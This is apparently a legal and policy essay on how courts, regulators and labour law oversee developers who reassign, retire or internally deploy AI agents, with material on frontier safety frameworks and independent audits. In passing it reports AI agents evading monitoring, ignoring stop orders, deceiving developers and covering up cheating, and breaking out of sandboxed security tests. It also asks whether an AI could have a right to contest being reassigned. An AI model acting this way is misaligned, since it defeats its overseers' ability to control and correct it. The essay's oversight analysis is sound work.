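When a developer reassigns one of its own agents, often nobody outside the company knows, whereas customers know when they lose access. Developers also use their strongest models internally before releasing them. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic's staff made substantial use of Claude Opus 4.7 before the public could.

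### Why outsiders see so little

Users, researchers, journalists and rivals notice what a released model does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these groups cannot observe internal use, so regulators depend on what the company tells them. By contrast, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must send regulators their trial plans before the trials begin.

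The internal version of a model can also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper write that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Changing a model's permissions can then raise the risk as much as releasing it would.

Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 code changes a month for its developer. Ten contain a dangerous flaw, and engineers catch nine of those before the code runs. If the developer then lets the agent run its own changes without review on the systems that train new models, all ten flaws get through. A safety test of the model would give the same result before and after this reassignment, because the model hasn't changed.

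### From drafting code to running the training systems

In this example, the developer is large enough for every current and proposed rule to apply, already uses the agent throughout the company, and sells the same model in the United States and Europe. Moving the agent from drafting code to running the training systems would have these consequences.

| Rules | Effect of the move |
|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois, once all are in force | The company must follow its own framework on internal use and summarise any risk assessment for the state |
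| FRONTIER Act, if passed | The company must follow its own framework, and licensed evaluators could examine the new work |
| EU Code of Practice | The company must reassess the risk if the move seriously undermines its earlier reasons for accepting it |
| Accident law | The company must take reasonable care, but usually nobody can sue before harm occurs |

None of these rules would require a public report on the move. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require one only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model. Under both laws, as under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a model means giving third parties access to it.

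Both laws deal with internal use through the developer's framework. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that under SB 53 the framework must address the risk that a model will get around the company's internal oversight. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines this phrase. The company in the example decided long ago to use its agent extensively, so it can argue that giving the agent a new job requires no new review. The state could answer that the framework must cover every catastrophic risk from internal use, including control over training. Even then, a court could enforce only what the company had promised to do about that risk.

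Large developers must send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company that never assessed the agent's reassignment would have nothing to summarise. Illinois sets the same interval, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, whereas New York requires the state office to agree to it (New York State Senate, 2026). Both states exempt the summaries from public records law, so a potential challenger will not see them.

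Officials will also learn little from the summaries, because they do not receive the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February with further training and new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company does not have to disclose anything if it considers each change too small to matter.

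An accident would not always reveal the move. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. If the agent simply kept running after an order to stop, and hurt nobody, the company might have nothing to report. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control within 72 hours.

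### Whether a new job counts as a new deployment

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a change in how a developer uses a model internally would not be a substantial modification. Only a change in how the developer deploys the model could be one, and the bill does not count internal use as deployment. The Commerce Department would have to write more detailed criteria, but courts would not have to accept an interpretation that extended the definition to internal work.

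Evaluators might still detect the reassignment under other parts of the bill. Their assessments would cover internal use, and they would have to report at least every six months. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, they would have to say so within seven days. But the developer has to give evaluators access only "upon request" and has no express duty to tell them that it has reassigned an agent, so they would need to know what to ask for.

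The department could also order an extra assessment after a substantial modification to a developer's "model, system, or operations". Putting an agent in charge of training is a change in operations by any ordinary reading, though the bill defines substantial modification only for models. In an emergency, the Secretary could stop the agent's new work while letting it continue to draft code.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code and model weights on request. It would bar developers who don't comply from deploying models, but Kwon and Casper explain that this ban has no effect until a model leaves the developer's custody. Officials are also unlikely to request the weights of a model they don't know exists.

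The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to treating reassignment as a separate event. Its text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists new tools and a material change in a model's use as possible reasons for a new risk assessment, and the agent's move involves both. But the company has to finish the assessment first only for changes that it puts on the market. For internal changes, it only has to update its report "within a reasonable amount of time", so the agent could already be running the training systems while staff were still deciding whether it should.

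These laws and bills let a reviewer ask whether the company kept its promises, reported honestly or created an unacceptable danger, but none sets a standard for judging whether it was right to reassign an agent to a particular job.

### Models that never leave the company

The EU's rules are less certain for a model that the developer never sells, and Pistillo regards it as an open question whether the AI Act applies. The argument for applying it is that the Act covers companies that put an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives an internal agent to staff in its Paris office seems to fit that description. Recital 97 then treats the model inside such a system as if it were on the market, which makes the duties on general-purpose models apply.

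The same recital exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Using an agent to sort staff holiday requests might qualify, but using one to train the company's next commercial model would be harder to exempt, because the company could not offer that product without the training.

Developers could also rely on two exemptions for research. One covers systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, a purpose that Kwon and Casper think should not include speeding up commercial development. The other covers research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. It may protect work on the new model, but it is harder to apply to the agent doing that work, which is already in service. A developer's better defence may be that it is not using the agent "in the Union",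 which would be hard to dispute if the agent ran in Texas for staff in San Francisco.

### Workers who share the workplace with an agent

Employees are more likely than anyone else to notice when a company reassigns an AI agent, and in some countries they can delay the change. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend AI tools it was already piloting until it had finished consulting its staff committee. The judge had to decide only whether the company had followed the required procedure, not whether the tools were safe.

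German works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a stronger right. An employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An agent that logs every command engineers send to the training systems would probably qualify. But in January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because the staff used private accounts whose data the employer could not see.

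Employers in the United States must bargain with a union over pay, hours and working conditions. In *Fibreboard v. NLRB* (1964), the Supreme Court applied this duty to a company that had replaced its maintenance workers with a contractor's staff. A union could argue that replacing engineers with an AI agent is similar. But few engineers at American AI developers belong to a union, and the duty to bargain does not let a union veto the replacement.

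These rights protect employees' jobs and privacy, but not people outside the company whom a badly trained model might injure. A very dangerous agent could avoid triggering them if it neither replaces nor monitors employees. The rights help public safety mainly indirectly, because a company that has to explain an agent's new role to its staff creates a record of the decision, and some of those employees will know enough to object.

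### Users of a retired model

Outsiders notice retirement more than any other form of reassignment. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the older model had helped with anxiety and depression and that its warmth "felt... human". Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. According to the Free Press Journal, users said the chatbot was more than a tool in more than 33% of the posts and described it as a companion in 22%.

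Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports that OpenAI restored the model within days but did not promise to keep it. OpenAI announced the final retirement in January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 21,000 people signed a petition against the decision. According to Small (2026), OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so even a small share of them is a large number of people.

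A court reviewing whether OpenAI took reasonable care in retiring GPT-4o would have faced people with opposite complaints. Some users depended on the model's warmth, while critics called it dangerously eager to agree and several wrongful death lawsuits mentioned it. An order to keep the model running would have forced OpenAI to continue supplying a product that other plaintiffs considered defective. Courts should therefore be very reluctant to prevent a retirement, even when many users are in real distress.

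Requiring notice is more reasonable. OpenAI already gives business customers more time than it gave ChatGPT's ordinary users. *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for workplaces and universities whose work relies on an older model. *Deprecations* lists a product for building agents that OpenAI planned to shut down on 30 November 2026, 180 days after the announcement. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, software developers could also keep using GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface after it left the app. A lonely user who did not know how to do that got a few weeks' warning, and contract law would add little unless OpenAI's terms promised more.

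### The AI system itself

No US court has to hear an AI system's objection to being reassigned. A federal appeals court reached a similar result for animals in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004). It held that whales and dolphins could not sue over the navy's use of sonar because Congress had not given them that right, though it accepted that Congress could do so. Legislatures could in theory give AI systems a similar right, but Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood.

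In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argued that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or capable enough as agents to matter morally. They did not claim that current models have feelings, but they asked companies to assess their systems for signs of consciousness and morally relevant agency and to prepare policies.

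Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, instead treat agents as fundamentally software. They worry that applying the law on human representatives directly to AI agents helps people who want to argue that software is conscious. Their position is easier for a court to apply because there is no accepted test for consciousness. But calling an agent software does not settle the moral question of whether it can suffer.

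Developers can account for that uncertainty through inexpensive voluntary commitments. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Even if no model has interests, preserving weights makes retirement reversible and lets experts in a later lawsuit test the model that allegedly caused the harm. A law could require developers to preserve weights for these practical reasons alone.

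Giving an AI system a legal right to keep its job would be much harder to defend. A developer that notices an agent evading monitoring needs to remove the agent's permissions within minutes, and a right to contest that decision would protect the agent when it was most dangerous.

### How far the comparison with staff goes

Employers make similar decisions about people, and courts rarely interfere. In nearly every US state, an employer can move a worker to other duties for almost any reason unless the move breaches a contract, violates a statute or has an unlawful motive. This is close to limited review, and a developer might ask why it should have less freedom to reassign its software than to reassign its staff.

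In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police sergeant alleged that her department had transferred her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay. The Supreme Court let her claim go ahead because she had to show only some harm from the transfer, not significant harm. The test does not depend on whether the department chose the right officer for the job. The outcome of *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006) also depended on the employer's motive. A railway had moved a forklift operator to dirtier and more strenuous work after she complained of harassment, and the Court upheld the jury's verdict for her.

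In both cases, the person who had been moved brought the complaint. The people at risk from an agent's new job are usually strangers, and employment law has never protected employers from strangers' claims. If a haulage firm assigns an unlicensed office clerk to drive a lorry and the clerk hits a cyclist, it is no defence that the clerk's contract allowed the transfer. The cyclist can sue the firm for carelessness in assigning the work. The firm is usually also liable for the clerk's own negligence on the job, however carefully it chose the driver. The comparison therefore supports at least a duty of reasonable care towards outsiders.

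The analogy to employees also fails because employers rely on employees' own reasons to behave well. An engineer put in charge of the training systems could lose a career or go to prison for sabotaging them, and might refuse an order that seemed reckless. Desai and Riedl doubt that incentives and penalties are the right way to control an AI agent. They would rely partly on technical limits, such as the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A training system can reject any command that lacks a human's approval, however persuasive the agent is. Such limits can be stricter than anything an employer could impose on a person, and an inspector can test them without predicting what the model will do.

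Misjudging an AI agent can also do more damage than misjudging one engineer, because the developer may have put a thousand copies to work the same evening, all with the same flaw.

Courts and regulators should review a developer's decision to take work away from an agent much less strictly than a decision to give it more. A worker who loses a post because of an unproven suspicion may have been treated unjustly, so employers often have to investigate first. Current law does not require developers to do this for an agent, and if the suspicion is wrong, the developer can restore the agent's permissions the next day. But if a developer gives an agent control of its training systems, a mistake may become part of the next model before anyone notices.

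## Whether developers, courts or regulators judge the risk best

Defenders of limited review believe developers are least likely to misjudge a model. Supporters of a suspension power trust officials more, and supporters of negligence law would let a judge decide once something has gone wrong. These views rest partly on factual claims, and by the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to test them roughly. Developers plainly know the most about their own models, but it is less clear how well they use that knowledge when caution costs them money, or whether outsiders who know less would do better.

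### What twelve companies have put in writing

Before a court can accept a developer's view of acceptable risk, it has to know what that view is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for this view in the published frameworks of twelve companies. They scored each framework on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it organises its decisions, and each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total.

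The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. The median company could therefore triple its score by making only promises that competitors have already made, which makes it hard to argue that stronger promises are impractical.

For a reviewer, the worst gap is in how companies define the risk they will accept. Every company scored below 25% on this, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A judge who defers to such a company on acceptable risk has no definite standard to apply, and may end up relying on what the company's lawyers say after an accident. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit.

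The scores measure documents, so a company can do well on promises it ignores, or badly despite having careful engineers. Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment exists, not whether it is wise. They also work or worked for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework that came third. AI Lab Watch, which scores more than frameworks, gave Meta 5%, compared with 21% here. The low median suggests that outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks whether developers judge risk well, but it doesn't prove that they judge it badly. Under laws like California's, a court would have to enforce those same frameworks.

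Companies can also withdraw their promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on, and called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right about strategy, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals continue. But a limit that a company can remove before it becomes a burden is weak evidence of how the company will behave under pressure.

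### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, the evaluation group that compared the frameworks in 2025, has taken the closest outside look at one developer's judgment. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR trusted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key field.

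The same thing happened in October with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, made the same best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They put much less weight on the company's safeguards and training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

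This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut passages, but it did neither.

When a company is right to keep its models in use but has poor reasons, the outcome of a review depends on the standard. The decision would easily pass a bad-faith test. A reviewer deciding afresh would also leave the models in use, because the risk is low. But a reviewer who asks whether the reasons support the decision might send it back. That reviewer would catch the poor reasoning, which is the more important problem. If the models are safe mainly because they are weak, the company will need better reasons as they get stronger.

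In November, METR and Anthropic differed over whether Anthropic's models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already passed the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version of that threshold among the changes since its previous report. A company that writes the threshold, revises it and decides whether a model has crossed it can resolve doubtful cases in its own favor even when it is honest.

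### Incidents that developers missed or misjudged

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tests the argument from expertise more directly. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two self-described sceptics of AI doom, notes that OpenAI's agents violated instructions and covered up cheating. The writers see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still find the case concerning.

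OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test behind the attack but reportedly saw no need to stop it. They got it wrong despite having facts that no judge or official had, which shows that having more information is not enough to judge a risk correctly. One incident cannot show how often this happens, because outsiders never hear about the tests that staff rightly stopped.

Anthropic at first missed some of the problems with its own systems. By late July it had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and had found three cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, and staff found the set in August only because they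 were assembling material to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes another lapse, an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

A developer knows a great deal about the risks it has looked for. In the August case, preparing evidence for an outsider led the developer to look further, and a court order to produce documents might have the same effect.

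It also matters whose expertise a court would be deferring to. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive can release a model over the objections of the people who test it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", as quoted in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Colleagues who stayed may disagree with him. But the argument that courts should defer because developers understand their models is strongest when the safety staff support a decision, and much weaker when an executive has overruled them, as in the case of the clinic.

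### Models that developers held back unasked

Developers have also been cautious without an order from a court or regulator. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and released the model in stages until November. Anthropic had the first of its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make one generally available until June. Until then, it gave selected partners access so that they could fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that the company probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing this. OpenAI's training pause in September is a weaker example, because it followed an escape.

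These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail, but they are weaker evidence that developers judge risk accurately. GPT-2 proved harmless, so OpenAI had overestimated the danger, and Mowshowitz suspects that other considerations sometimes drove Anthropic's decisions. Both companies were also free to do the opposite. A legislature has to plan for the least careful developer too, which may be short of money and two weeks behind a rival.

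### Hindsight in the courtroom

The main doubt about courts is whether anyone can judge a precaution fairly after learning that a disaster followed. In 1995 the psychologist Kim Kamin and the law professor Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this with a case about a city that could pay for an extra precaution against flooding. One group read the evidence as if at a hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should take the precaution. Another group read parallel evidence as if at a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take it.

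Only 24% of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent. The second group also thought the flood had been more likely. Kamin and Rachlinski gave a third group the trial version with a procedure meant to counteract hindsight, and it made no significant difference. If release decisions follow the same pattern, a developer could make a choice that three in four people would have approved beforehand and still be found negligent more often than not after an accident.

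People may be partly right to raise their estimate of a risk after a disaster. Suppose experts thought it equally likely that a release carried a 1% or a 10% chance of disaster, an average of 5.5%. A disaster is ten times as likely if the higher figure was right, so once it has happened, the odds favour that figure by ten to one, and a rational estimate of the original risk rises to about 9%. But a negligence court has to judge the company by the 5.5%, because nobody could have known more at the time. Jurors who can't separate the 5.5% from the 9% will ask for precautions that were not worth taking.

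Kamin and Rachlinski's participants were not judges, and they did not hear live witnesses or deliberate with other jurors. But judges are also prone to hindsight bias. Rachlinski, Chris Guthrie and Andrew Wistrich later described a lawsuit to 167 US magistrate judges, told each of them one of three possible results of the appeal, and asked which result they would have predicted. The judges tended to choose the one they had been told.

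In a more encouraging experiment, the same three researchers asked about 900 judges to rule on police searches. Judges who knew that a search had turned up evidence thought this had been more likely from the start than other judges did, but they were no more willing to call the search lawful. The detailed rules and precedents in search law may have kept their rulings steady. If so, a court can probably be trusted to decide whether a company ran the tests it had promised, even after a disaster. The danger of hindsight bias is greater when the only question is whether the company should have done more.

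### Experts and sealed evidence

Judges can have experts help them understand a model. In US federal courts, each side hires its own experts, and the judge decides whether their methods are reliable enough for a jury to hear their testimony. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge considers whether anyone has tested and reviewed the method, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists accept it.

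Many AI safety tests would struggle to meet those criteria. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic itself has warned that existing tests can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that results can change with details such as the order of the possible answers. Its Risk Report also lists as a limitation the possibility that models detect tests more often than the company believes. A strict judge might exclude the experts on both sides, in which case the party with the burden of proof, usually the victim, would lose.

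A judge can also appoint neutral experts. During the US lawsuits over silicone breast implants, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists in 1996. At the end of 1998, they reported finding no reliable evidence that the implants caused the diseases the plaintiffs blamed on them. The panel did careful work, but its report came too late for Dow Corning, one of the main manufacturers, which had filed for bankruptcy in 1995. If a panel took two years to report on an AI model, the developer might have replaced the model several times by then.

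Courts can compel a company to hand over its records, which gives them one clear advantage over voluntary evaluators. A plaintiff whose claim survives the first motion to dismiss can demand access, whereas METR had to persuade Anthropic to grant it for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Anthropic's concern that the material could help other developers go faster is reasonable, but a court can address it by sealing the record. In software disputes, judges routinely let the other side's lawyers and outside experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection, and forbid them to show it to their own client's engineers. The judge still sees the full record, and only the published opinion is redacted.

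When the evidence is still too hard to assess, judges tend to defer to someone else. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) recounts that Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the Supreme Court's best-known opinion on deferring to agencies, admitted during the deliberations that "when I get so confused, I go with the agency". Courts still check the agency's reasons and record, which makes this habit less worrying. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo 2025) argues that such checks can partly make up for a judge's lack of expertise. A court could check a developer's reasons in the same way, but developers mostly have no legal duty to compile the kind of record that agencies must.

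### What regulators can see, and who can lean on them

A regulator with enough staff can build up knowledge that a judge hearing one case never will. The EU's AI Office has about three safety specialists for each leading developer. Independent evaluators are also scarce. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access similar to its employees' and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*).

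Small teams can still find important things when they can choose what to examine. Over about 11 weeks, Anthropic gave METR's researchers internal data and let them interview staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports the researchers' estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. A regulator with three people per company may therefore benefit more from access than from doubling its staff.

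Political pressure is harder to fix. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo describes the ruling as part of a wider change in which the government has also cut its expert workforce and made some career officials easier to fire. The ruling makes little difference to the Commerce Secretary, who would hold the power of suspension under the FRONTIER Act and whom the president could always dismiss at will. But Congress can no longer use an obvious remedy, which was to give that power to a commission whose members the president could not dismiss for disagreeing with him.

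Regulators' speed varies greatly with the procedure they use. Caputo cites a revision of the US standard for fine particle pollution, in which officials took three years to change one number and had to process 700,000 public comments. At that pace, a rule on testing AI agents would be obsolete before it took effect. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models out of service in an evening, but it published no criteria and consulted no outsiders. Neither procedure is a good model, but an agency could write its general rules slowly and in public while keeping an emergency power to act quickly on particular dangers.

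Officials also have their own incentives. They may have to explain themselves to a legislature if they approve a model that then causes a disaster, but if they delay a useful model, the people it would have helped will seldom find out. This might make regulators too cautious, though pressure from a rich, admired industry in a hurry can push them the other way.

### How Boeing certified its own aircraft

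The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. Boeing paid the unit's members and managed their careers.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers did not know about the change because Boeing had not sent them documents describing it in detail. In effect, they had reviewed a less powerful system than the one that flew. A safety test of an AI agent similarly becomes outdated when the developer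 gives the agent new permissions.

Boeing assumed in its safety case for the 737 MAX that pilots would react to a malfunction of the plane's MCAS flight-control software within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A House committee found in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this and did not tell the agency. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated the software on a Lion Air flight. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

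FAA staff then estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed another 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

The Boeing case is strong evidence against letting a regulator adopt a company's judgment as its own. It is weaker evidence against regulators in general, because the FAA's analysts got the danger roughly right once they made their own estimate, though their leaders did not act on it. It also doesn't show that all delegation is unsafe, since US airlines had very few passenger deaths in the 2010s under the same system. The failure was that bad news did not get from Boeing's test pilots to its authorised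 employees, or from them to the FAA.

The Boeing 737 MAX case also shows how little a test of bad faith can achieve in court. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. Only one of them stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. Shareholders settled their suit against the directors. Congress relied instead on prevention, passing a law in December 2020 that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and bars managers from interfering with them.

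### Deference to audit

Caputo proposes "deference to audit", a way for courts to review decisions they can't fully understand. He writes about government agencies that use AI tools, for instance to decide claims for disability benefits. A judge would ask whether the agency had put the tool through rigorous technical audits, under set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The judge would not defer to the agency's expertise or try to analyze the algorithm itself.

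The agency would have to keep a dossier on each tool, covering the tool's purpose, data and performance, how testers tried to break it, how the agency monitors it, and which official is responsible. If an update materially changed the results, for example by raising the share of claims the tool rejects, the agency would have to revise the dossier and give notice of the change. People affected by a decision could challenge it by pointing to a gap in the dossier, such as a known failure that nobody had addressed.

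The idea works well in the clinic's case. If an independent auditor had tested the company's monitoring against attacks on small organisations and found that it caught nearly all of them, the chief executive would have had evidence to support his or her reply to the safety team, and a court could reasonably accept the release. If the auditor had checked only that the company followed its framework, as in Illinois, the clinic's objection would still be unanswered and the company would get no deference on that point. If the company moved the agent to more dangerous work, it would lose the deference until someone had audited the new use.

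An agency can be biased or careless, but unlike a company, it doesn't earn more money by approving its own tool. The agency's dossier would also be part of the record that its opponents can use in court, whereas a company has commercial reasons to hide much of its own. Deferring to an agency leaves its decision in place, while deferring to a company that an injured person has sued leaves that person without compensation. It would be fairer for an audit to create a presumption of reasonable care, which the victim could rebut by showing that the auditor overlooked an obvious danger or never saw the relevant tests.

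Much then depends on the auditor, especially on who chooses and pays it. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan kept this arrangement for some plants and randomly assigned auditors to others. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements.

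The auditors the plants had chosen tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the limit, and the plants began to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the source of the money. Measuring smoke is also far easier than judging a model, so an AI auditor has more room to slant a verdict unnoticed.

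METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by relying on donations and refusing fees, though the companies it evaluates give it free use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes without qualification that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, shares a building with some AI company staff, and can work at Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees. The criticism that it depends on Anthropic for access is sound. The charge that it is too close to the company fits less well with what METR has published, since a captured evaluator would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. Even so, a court should not have to rely on the integrity of one small organisation.

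A law could copy the Gujarat design. Developers would pay into a fund, a public agency would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. The auditors would need a legal right of access that the company could not withdraw after a bad report. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would have a right of access, but the developer would still hire them. Without independent assignment, deferring to audits could repeat the FAA's mistake of letting an examiner chosen by the company settle the matter.

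### What evidence would shift each side

Defenders of limited review could test their confidence in developers' judgment. Before each release, a company would record the probability of a specified kind of incident within six months and deposit the figure with a third party. Suppose it gave a 5% chance for each of 40 releases. If those estimates were accurate, about two incidents would be expected, and there would be a less than 2% chance of six or more. Six or more would therefore be strong evidence of overconfidence, while two or three would support the company's claim to know its models. Catastrophes are too rare for this method to measure how well a developer predicts them, but a developer that misjudges small incidents has a weak claim to deference on large ones.

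A record of the releases that executives approved over safety staff's objections would also help. If those releases led to no more trouble than others, executives would have a good case for keeping the final say. If they led to much more, courts would have a reason to treat an overruled objection as evidence of carelessness.

People who distrust courts rely heavily on Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment about a flood. Researchers could repeat it with experienced judges, a realistic decision to release an AI system, and the kind of sealed test results that a court would see. If judges who knew of a disaster found negligence about as often as judges who did not, the objection that hindsight biases courts would be much weaker. A gap as large as the one in the original experiment would strengthen the case for specific duties over a general duty of care.

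The US government could show how well regulators judge risk by releasing, at least to Congress, the assessment behind its restriction of Anthropic's models in June. If officials had found a danger the company had missed, sceptics of a suspension power would have to take the department's judgment more seriously. If the assessment contains little beyond the report by Amazon's researchers, supporters of that power should want a judge involved much earlier. The AI Office could run a clearer test by evaluating a leading model itself and comparing its results with the risk report the developer had already filed.
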